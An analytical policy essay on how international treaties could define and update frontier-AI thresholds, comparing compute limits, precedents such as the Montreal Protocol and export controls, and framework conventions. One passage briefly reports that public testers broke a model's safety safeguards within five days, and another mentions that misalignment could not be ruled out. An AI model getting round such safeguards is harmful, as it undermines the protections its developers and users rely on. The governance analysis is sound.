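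The same review describes a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues that uses two qualitative thresholds. Only an international laboratory could develop AI beyond a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop it beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. These terms would stay relevant longer than any FLOP threshold, but a company planning a training run could not tell from them whether it needed permission.

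Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, focus on the process of developing and deploying frontier AI, which they argue states can constrain in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Auditing this process doesn't require predicting what the resulting model will do. However, auditors still have to know which companies to examine, so a treaty of this kind also needs a threshold or a list of developers.

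Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement based on chips, under which states could import the most advanced ones only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers worldwide. Belfield still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which training runs need extra scrutiny, and expects it to rise so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems.

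MIRI expects the threshold to fall, because it wants the threshold to track how dangerous a model is, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve. Belfield's threshold tracks the size of the largest training runs, so it would rise as those runs grow. Negotiators who agreed on 10²⁶ FLOP without settling which of these the threshold should track would probably disagree about the first change to it.

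### Objections and the drafters' replies

#### Harmless uses

A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop much harmless work. MIRI's draft would have barred the hypothetical company from training an ordinary chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however safe the result. *A Narrow Path* would have required the company to get a licence, and *Keep the Future Human* would have required it to register the run.

MIRI admits that its agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry. It replies that people could keep today's models, that the exemptions protect specialised uses, and that avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would reasonably want a higher limit, and a better definition would not settle that disagreement.

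#### Progress below the limit

Developers could also make dangerous progress without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP. According to a study the drafters cite, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery might come with little warning, and AI built in a completely different way might need far less compute.

The drafters respond by restricting research as well. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and states would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes practical. But research has no unit like FLOP, so the parties would have to define the banned research in words. Work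 on faster matrix multiplication, for example, might help weather forecasters, AI developers or both. The FLOP thresholds, the draft's most precise limit, therefore depend on a much vaguer definition of banned research, and disputes would probably shift to that definition.

A simpler way to evade the rules is to split the work into several runs. The post-training limit applies to a "run", and the definitions don't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total more than 10²³, although each would be small enough to need no approval. Inspectors at a monitored facility might notice the pattern, but the rule would be clearer if it counted the total for each model. *Keep the Future Human* does this by adding the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the original training compute.

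#### Exemptions

Governments would have strong reasons to seek exemptions. MIRI's exemptions include "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General" of the technical body, so a state that wanted a larger general-purpose model could present it as a medical project. The draft relies on international oversight and the two vetoes to prevent this.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council for each exemption. The later version lets the United States and China each refuse an exemption, which makes it harder for either to quietly exempt itself. But the two could also trade approvals, and other countries would have no vote to stop them.

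Unlike the European AI Act, the draft has no general exemption for armed forces. Its training limits apply to governments as well as companies, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. A state might therefore gain some of the secrecy of a military exemption by declaring its largest data centre sensitive.

Letting people keep old models is also an exemption, and it gives developers a reason to rush to finish training before the agreement takes effect. A developer that finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the day before could use the model indefinitely, while a competitor that finished a day later would have broken the law. The MIRI draft could instead use a cutoff date that had already passed, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, and exempt only models that existed before negotiations began, though nobody could recall parameters already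 published.

#### Political support

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the US and China. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposed treaty, concedes that the perceived benefits of AI could be very high and that its market is much larger than those of other technologies that treaties have restricted. The speaker replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would also kill the people who built it.

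That reply works only for governments that believe such a system would be uncontrollable. MIRI's drafters accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

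## Procedures for updating a definition

Changing the main text of a treaty is slow. The parties must negotiate an amendment, and each government must then ratify it, often with its legislature's consent. A state that never ratifies normally stays under the old rule. A compute threshold could be badly out of date before enough governments had ratified a new one. Some older treaties have a quicker procedure for updating technical details, which drafters of an AI agreement could copy.

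### Faster procedures in existing treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment", which does not need ratification. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting of the parties, who try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it.

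The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The parties made these decisions by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each state ratifies.

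The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare. Any party can propose a change, and the convention's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it passes. If any party objects, the conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the official notice of approval.

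The parties first changed the schedules this way after the Salisbury attack of March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents that October, and the Council agreed in January 2019. Russia objected and pressed its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. The delay did little harm because the convention's general ban already covered the agents. An AI treaty that defined frontier AI only by a numerical threshold would have no such protection while its parties debated a change.

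Governments at the International Maritime Organization use a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. An earlier version of the organization's main convention on ship safety required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment expressly, and the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never came into force. Under the 1974 version, once two-thirds of the parties voting in a committee adopt a technical amendment, it binds every party that does not object. It does not take effect, however, if more than a third of all parties object, or if the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

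| Procedure | Vote | Time from proposal to effect | Does it bind objectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority of both groups | About 1 year | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention simplified change | No objection, or a conference decision by consensus or two-thirds | About 1 year if nobody objects | Yes |
| Ship safety convention, tacit acceptance | Two-thirds in committee, then too few objections to block | About 2 years at the fastest | No |

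If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a sixth of its initial level in the year a Montreal Protocol adjustment takes, and to a thirty-sixth in the two years a ship safety amendment takes. Negotiators would have to forecast progress to choose a threshold suited to the date it takes effect.

An opt-out would also work less well for AI than for ships. A ship that ignores a safety rule may run into trouble with inspectors in foreign ports, so its government gains little by objecting. If the United States opted out of a lower compute threshold, China would have an obvious reason to do the same.

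### Forty years of limits on computers

Export controls on computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because governments had to keep revising a numerical limit as computers improved quickly. During the Cold War, Western allies coordinated their controls through a committee, CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not legally binding, succeeded it in 1996. Its members agree on a common control list by consensus and then put it into national law.

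From the early 1990s, governments measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. Like FLOP/s, this is a measure of speed, not of total operations. The United States also set its own limits for different groups of countries, and exporters needed a licence for computers above them. The table shows the American limits for civilian buyers in a group that included China, Russia and India.

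| Announced | Limit (Mtops) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The limit stayed the same for almost four years, then rose in five steps over the next two and a half years to 27 times its original level. The Wassenaar members' common threshold also rose, from 6,500 Mtops in 2000 to 190,000 a few years later. Ordinary computers had become fast enough to need licences. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer with pictures of tanks and boasted that the government classed the machine as a weapon.

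In 1997, Congress made updating harder by passing a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 Mtops. The president could raise that threshold only by reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days, while chips kept improving. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Higher limits could not fix the unit itself. A buyer could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a supercomputer. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace Mtops with "adjusted peak performance", and the United States adopted the new measure in April 2006:

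Adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

Here V is the speed of a computer's vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and N is the speed of its other processors. Both are measured in trillions of operations a second on 64-bit numbers. The first threshold was 0.75. A machine with 1,000 ordinary processors, each performing 2 billion operations a second, would score 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and need no licence. With equally fast vector processors instead, it would score 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and need one. The members have since raised the threshold in steps to 70, more than ninety times the original.

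The new measure counts only 64-bit operations, while developers train AI mostly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. So when the United States wanted to keep AI chips from China in October 2022, it wrote a separate rule based on a chip's processing performance and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the threshold. A year later, American officials dropped the data-speed test and tightened the rule.

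The history suggests that drafters need a procedure for changing the unit of measurement as well as the threshold. Treaty parties that could only adjust a FLOP threshold could not respond quickly if developers moved most of their work into something not measured by training compute. Requiring consensus can also slow updates. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have found it harder to agree on changes, so several governments have adopted new controls without waiting for the group.

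The precedent is misleading in one respect. Officials raised the computer limits because restricting a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere achieves little. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would usually need to lower its threshold, and companies would have much less reason to ask for that.

### The European Union's threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted by the main law. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period, but neither has to approve it. The Commission lists the threshold among the few parts of the AI Act that it can amend without the full legislative procedure. The law firm Pinsent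 Masons describes updating the threshold when necessary as a statutory duty.

*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France wanted a new threshold by 2 August 2025, when the relevant rules would start to apply. A month later, *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, 2025) noted that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds, and that the Commission was short of resources.

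By July, Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It could draw on technical advice from a pool of experts that its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), had coordinated from September 2024 to June 2025. One of the experts' six reports dealt with training compute thresholds.

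In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but gave less priority to the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later it still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Almost two years after France's request, a procedure that nominally takes months had produced no change.

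Supporters of a higher threshold are right that 10²⁵ no longer covers only a handful of models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least that much compute, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Raising it to 10²⁶ would shorten the list only briefly. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. There is reason to treat these counts cautiously, because Epoch AI has to estimate compute for many models from their benchmark scores, and Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders' guesses for its own models were too high.

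But Anthropic's disclosure also supports lowering the threshold, since a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss models at the frontier. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art", which could justify either raising or lowering it. The phrase could refer to the size of the largest training runs, as Belfield's threshold does, or to the compute that a highly capable model now needs, which is closer to MIRI's approach. Negotiators would have to settle which meaning applies before a treaty gave any body the power to update a threshold.

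The Commission could instead designate individual models below the threshold, which would let it cover an unusually efficient model without changing the threshold itself. According to the European Commission's text of Article 52, it must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, and a developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. No such designation of a model below the threshold had become public by early December 2026.

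Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that developers' own criteria still partly decide what "frontier" means. The complaint applies more to the companies' safety frameworks than to the compute threshold, which the Commission could have changed but didn't.

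### California's review and two versions of SB 1047

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will stay in place unless the legislature passes a new law to change it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of the bill that approached the problem differently. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.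 As methods improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less and less compute, without any action by officials.

The idea was ingenious, but the model it referred to may not have existed. The same paper notes that the most capable models of the time had taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, and the first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch's data came out in 2025. Developers would have had to guess what the reference model could do and compare their own models with that guess. Drafters who like the idea should name an actual model and keep a copy for testing, as scientists once kept a metal bar to define the metre. They would also need new tests whenever models became too capable for the old ones.

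The final version of the bill dropped the comparison. Until 2027, it would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. After that, the Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations, which would have stayed at 10²⁶ if the agency did nothing. The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, so the bill had the same weakness as New York's original cost test.

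American agencies can also be slow. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did when it tightened its chip controls in October 2023.

Courts are now also less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of the Department of Energy, which decided in 2010 that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the department in 2011, when judges had to defer to any reasonable interpretation, but the Supreme Court abolished that rule in 2024. If a law authorised an agency only to reset a compute threshold, the agency might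 not be able to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough.

### Formulas, moving comparisons, experts and expiry dates

Drafters could avoid votes by using a formula to update the threshold. Suppose a treaty divides a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by six every year. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10²³. If efficiency had improved threefold a year, reaching the capability that worried the parties would still take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold would be one-eighth of what it needed to be. If efficiency had improved ninefold a year, reaching that capability would take only 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold would be more than three times too high. Errors of that size are tolerable for a duty to report but serious for a ban. Even so, an imperfect formula may do better than a fixed number that nobody changes, because the formula keeps adjusting the threshold even if the parties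 do nothing.

Relative definitions, such as "within a year of the best model", also change without a vote. *Legal Considerations* describes a variant based on how well regulators understand a model. American law on toxic substances restricts the manufacture of any chemical that is not on a government list. A similar AI rule would drop models from the frontier category once officials knew their capabilities and risks, though somebody would still have to decide when they knew enough. Relative definitions also work badly if a treaty succeeds in limiting training. The best permitted model would stay the same while more and more developers caught up with it, and a secret model in one country could change the frontier without anyone else knowing.

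An expert body can respond to a discovery that no formula was written to cover. Its influence depends mostly on what happens if governments do nothing. California's reviewers need the legislature to act on their recommendations, whereas under a rule like tacit acceptance, an expert body's recommendation would take effect unless enough governments objected. States would probably give experts that much power only over a narrow question, such as how much compute it now takes to match a named model.

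An expiry date makes the parties decide whether to renew, but it lets every party demand something in return for agreeing. It suits a temporary measure better than a permanent ban.

### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties to a compute limit should raise it, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed and some weaker states have not. Finke reviews nine earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds that none has criteria for ending once its purpose is achieved. Their terms on ending mostly cover states that want to leave early.

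Finke judges possible conditions by whether they accurately show that the risk has fallen, then by how much sovereignty they preserve, how easy they are to verify, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
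| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Preparedness has improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It gets the best score for accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it. Finke considers a council of experts that would judge progress on specific problems, such as making models resist attempts to extract harmful answers. In one experiment the paper describes, no tester broke a model's safeguards on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first result would have raised the limit too soon. Counting incidents has a different flaw, since anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

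Finke proposes restricting training first and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. The parties would have to agree to these conditions, and if they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a state could leave on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke reasons that the parties need to be able to respond if an outsider starts building one.

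The plan deals sensibly with what people don't yet know, but it doesn't make clear what happens to the limit if governments can't agree on an extension. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, any government that wants the limit to end can end it by refusing, and developers who expect that can stockpile chips and research while they wait. Finke notices the danger of stockpiling. However, Finke discusses only raising the limit, while acknowledging that better algorithms will keep improving the AI that stays beneath it. A limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP already becomes looser every year, so the organisation would also need the power to propose reductions.

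### Lobbying and consent

An easy procedure gives companies and governments more chances to press for a number that suits them. Computer makers lobbied for higher export limits, and every change to the American limit in the table relaxed it. France and Germany openly linked a higher European threshold to the interests of local companies. But a slow procedure favours those who like the existing number, and they can lobby against changing it. Ease of updating also doesn't guarantee that lobbying succeeds, since the European threshold has so far not changed despite pressure from two of the largest member states. A treaty could reduce the risk of lobbyists weakening a limit by requiring a larger majority to loosen it than to tighten it, and by making the responsible body publish its reasons and evidence.

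The objection about consent is harder to answer. A legislature that ratified a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might see its companies bound by 10²⁴ two years later because other countries voted for it. In 2006 an American appeals court considered a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It treated the decision as a political commitment that American courts could not enforce, partly because letting an international body make American law would raise constitutional problems. The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, but it shows that an update can bind the United States internationally and still have no effect on its companies until Congress or an agency acts.

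The Montreal Protocol's double majority gives a minority some protection. If an AI treaty required a majority of the states with frontier developers as well as a majority of the rest, and only the United States and China were in the first group, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. They probably wouldn't sign without that veto, but it would also let either of them keep an outdated threshold in force.

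Legislatures could instead ratify a range, within which the parties could move the threshold by vote. Legislatures would then know the strictest rule they were accepting. The range would have to be wide, though. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and was lowered to match would reach 10²⁴ in a little over two and a half years. If the range ended there, the parties would need a new ratification to go any lower.

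## Framework conventions that leave the definition for later

Governments that can't agree on a threshold, or even on a range for one, could sign a framework convention now and define frontier AI later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) explains that such a treaty normally states its objectives, commits the parties to broad duties, and sets up a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The duties apply from the start, but a government can do very little and still claim to meet them. Specific rules come later in protocols, which are separate treaties that a party to the convention can refuse to join.

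Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, points out that ordinary treaty law applies to both the framework convention and its later protocols. Using a framework convention is therefore not in itself easier or more flexible than negotiating a single treaty.

### What negotiators can postpone

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer left almost all the specifics for later. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), in "The World and Japan" Database, defines the ozone layer and the "adverse effects" of changing it, but not the chemicals that parties would have to control. It sets no limits and mainly requires parties to take "appropriate measures".

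Other conventions postponed less. The 1992 climate convention defined greenhouse gases but set no numerical limit for the "dangerous" human interference with the climate that it aimed to prevent. The parties put no temperature goal into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for shipping waste and left only liability for a later protocol.

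In an AI convention, states could promise to address "advanced AI" without defining it. They could instead agree to cover models above a training compute threshold and set the threshold later. Or they could require reports of every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and postpone only the decision on whether to limit such runs. The last option leaves the least to settle later, though governments that accept a definition for reporting might still contest it once it determined what was banned.

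### How long the protocols took

The table shows the first protocol that states added to each of five framework conventions.

| Subject | Convention adopted | First later protocol | Protocol in force | Years from convention to binding protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
| Biodiversity | 1992 | Genetically modified organisms, 2000 | 2003 | 11 |
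| Climate | 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2005 | 13 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | Illicit trade, 2012 | 2018 | 15 |
| Conventional weapons (CCW) | 1980 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | 1998 | 18 |

Supporters of framework conventions often cite the ozone treaties. The 36 states at the Vienna conference had hoped to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but their working group had not finished a protocol. In the conference's final act, included in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), they asked for the work to continue and authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol that year, and it defined the substances it controlled by listing five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons.

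The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, and a United Nations handbook dates the first meeting of its parties to 1989. The institutions it created therefore had no part in drafting the Montreal Protocol. An existing working group and a resolution that specified a date probably mattered more.

*One, Two or One and a Half Protocols* (Morgenstern, 2009) explains that the climate convention has nearly universal membership, while the Kyoto Protocol limited only developed states' emissions. Negotiators adopted the protocol within six years of the convention, but ratification took another seven. The protocol could not take effect until developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States, which produced more than a third of those emissions, decided in 2001 not to ratify. The protocol then needed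 Russia's ratification, which came only in late 2004.

The tobacco convention postponed less than the climate convention did. It gave parties three years, for example, to require health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet. ASIL's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* lists further subjects that the parties intended to cover in protocols, including advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability, but only illicit trade has a protocol. *From public health to international law*, which discussed possible protocols before states adopted the convention, describes the premise that dividing obligations into "smaller, more manageable pieces" helps to achieve the overall goal.

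The tobacco convention's definition covers products made wholly or partly from tobacco leaf, and the parties also had to apply it to new products. In 2018 the conference of the parties recognised that devices which heat tobacco without burning it are tobacco products, and it did not need a protocol to do so. E-cigarettes are harder to fit under the definition because their liquid contains nicotine but no leaf.

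The CCW began with three protocols in 1980. Its parties added one on blinding lasers in 1995, one on unexploded munitions in 2003, and none since. In 2011 they failed to agree on a protocol for cluster munitions, three years after other governments had banned them outside the CCW. Løvold concludes from November's conference that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons will also have to negotiate outside the CCW.

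### Why some protocols came quickly

Voting rules explain only part of the difference. The CCW's consensus rule has blocked protocols, but states adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same rule, when hardly any armed force had deployed them. The tobacco convention lets three-quarters of the parties adopt a protocol if they can't reach consensus, yet its first protocol still took nine years.

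Scientific consensus doesn't explain it either. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna conference, and researchers confirmed that CFCs were the main cause only after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol. The harm from smoking had been clear for decades before the tobacco talks began.

The number of producers and the availability of substitutes fit the record better. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years. By contrast, every economy burned fossil fuels, and in the 1990s the alternatives were expensive. A protocol against tobacco smuggling needed customs services in many countries to cooperate. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that protocols come faster when few companies have to change and the change costs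 them little.

Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but no comparable substitute. Refrigerator makers could switch to another coolant and keep selling refrigerators, but a developer that gave up its most capable model would lose an advantage that its competitors might keep. Developers would give up much less by reporting a training run than by abandoning one, so a protocol on reporting could plausibly follow a convention quickly, while one that limited training would probably be slow.

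### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A framework convention on AI and human rights already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began negotiating it in the spring of 2022 and adopted it in May 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) notes that non-European governments, companies and civil society groups also took part in the negotiations.

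The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". This definition covers both spam filters and Claude. The convention has no frontier category, compute threshold or capability test. Parties must instead take measures suited to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This suits the convention's purpose, since even a small program can violate people's rights by wrongly cutting off their welfare payments.

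The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use, so a model still in training would usually be exempt, whatever its size.

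Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. The declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, show three approaches. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. The Union thus brings its own frontier category, with the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, while other parties may have none. The convention has left the definition to national law rather than to a protocol.

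By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but only the Union had ratified it, in May. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the latest signature, Albania's, in June. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Union is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, a three-month waiting period would delay entry into force until April 2027, almost three years after adoption.

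The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Villalobos and Maas note that states that did not take part in the negotiations can join only if all the parties agree. They add that India stayed out of the Council's earlier convention on cybercrime partly because it had not helped write it. Amending the AI convention to add a frontier category would require every party's acceptance, so a new treaty might be easier.

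### Proposals for a wider convention

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework treaty open to all states. To save time, the treaty could create only a conference of the parties and leave other institutions to protocols. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to safe AI, sharing of its benefits and military use, and would start with catastrophic risks. A core group of states could adopt that first protocol, though it should eventually apply everywhere.

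The safety protocol would sort AI into four tiers by the risk it poses to the world. AI in the lowest tier, with negligible risk, would need no common rules, and AI in the next, with manageable risk, would require a licence under common standards. Above these, only an international laboratory could take "tolerable" risks, and nobody could yet take "unacceptable" ones.

A political council would decide how much risk each tier covers. A scientific commission would then assess which models belong in each tier, using capability tests and proxies such as training compute, and would revise its assessments as technology changed. Neither the convention nor the protocol would have to define frontier AI.

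Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that the council could borrow standards from other dangerous industries. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. If scientists disagreed about a model, the council would rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. Suppose it set the same limit for a global catastrophe, and experts' estimates for one model ran from one in a million a year to one in a thousand. The highest estimate would put the model over the limit. A government that wanted to permit the model would then argue that this estimate was unreasonable, so the dispute over the definition would move to the standing commission, which is at least a better place for it than an exchange of accusations between Washington and Beijing.

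Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid, which would be vague where governments disagree but contain specific duties and verification where they already agree. They think it could prohibit highly advanced AI that can plan over long periods, might be misaligned (pursue goals its developers did not intend) or would be very easy to misuse. The scope of these red lines is unsettled. Read literally, they could cover today's leading models, which already work on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR also found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. If the parties meant something narrower, they would have to agree on the definition they had hoped to postpone.

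### What deferral gains

Deferring the definition could keep the main rivals in one set of negotiations. Villalobos and Maas warn that there may otherwise be two competing treaties, one among the United States and its allies on model safety and another, perhaps led by China, on sharing benefits and stricter control of risks. A convention with general commitments on both subjects might attract both groups. The climate talks offer some support for this, because the United States stayed in the UN climate convention after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol and later helped negotiate the Paris Agreement.

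A convention could also begin collecting evidence before its parties agreed on a limit. Its secretariat could gather companies' reports of training compute, and national institutes could run the same tests and compare results. Negotiators would then know more when they chose a threshold. A regular conference would suit proposals that require thresholds to be revised often. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty whose parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider its compute threshold. They also cite researchers who would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

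These benefits depend on what the convention requires at the start. If governments didn't have to report anything, the secretariat would have little evidence to share. The ozone talks also show that states can create a working group without a treaty, which weakens the argument for using a framework convention to set up early institutions.

### What deferral costs

The obvious drawback is delay. The ozone treaties took just under four years from the adoption of the Vienna Convention to the entry into force of the Montreal Protocol, the fastest case in the table. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 60 over that period, or by more than 800 at sixfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at signature would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP when the first protocol became binding. Extrapolating those rates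 over four years is uncertain, but even the slower one would put the capability within reach of far more developers.

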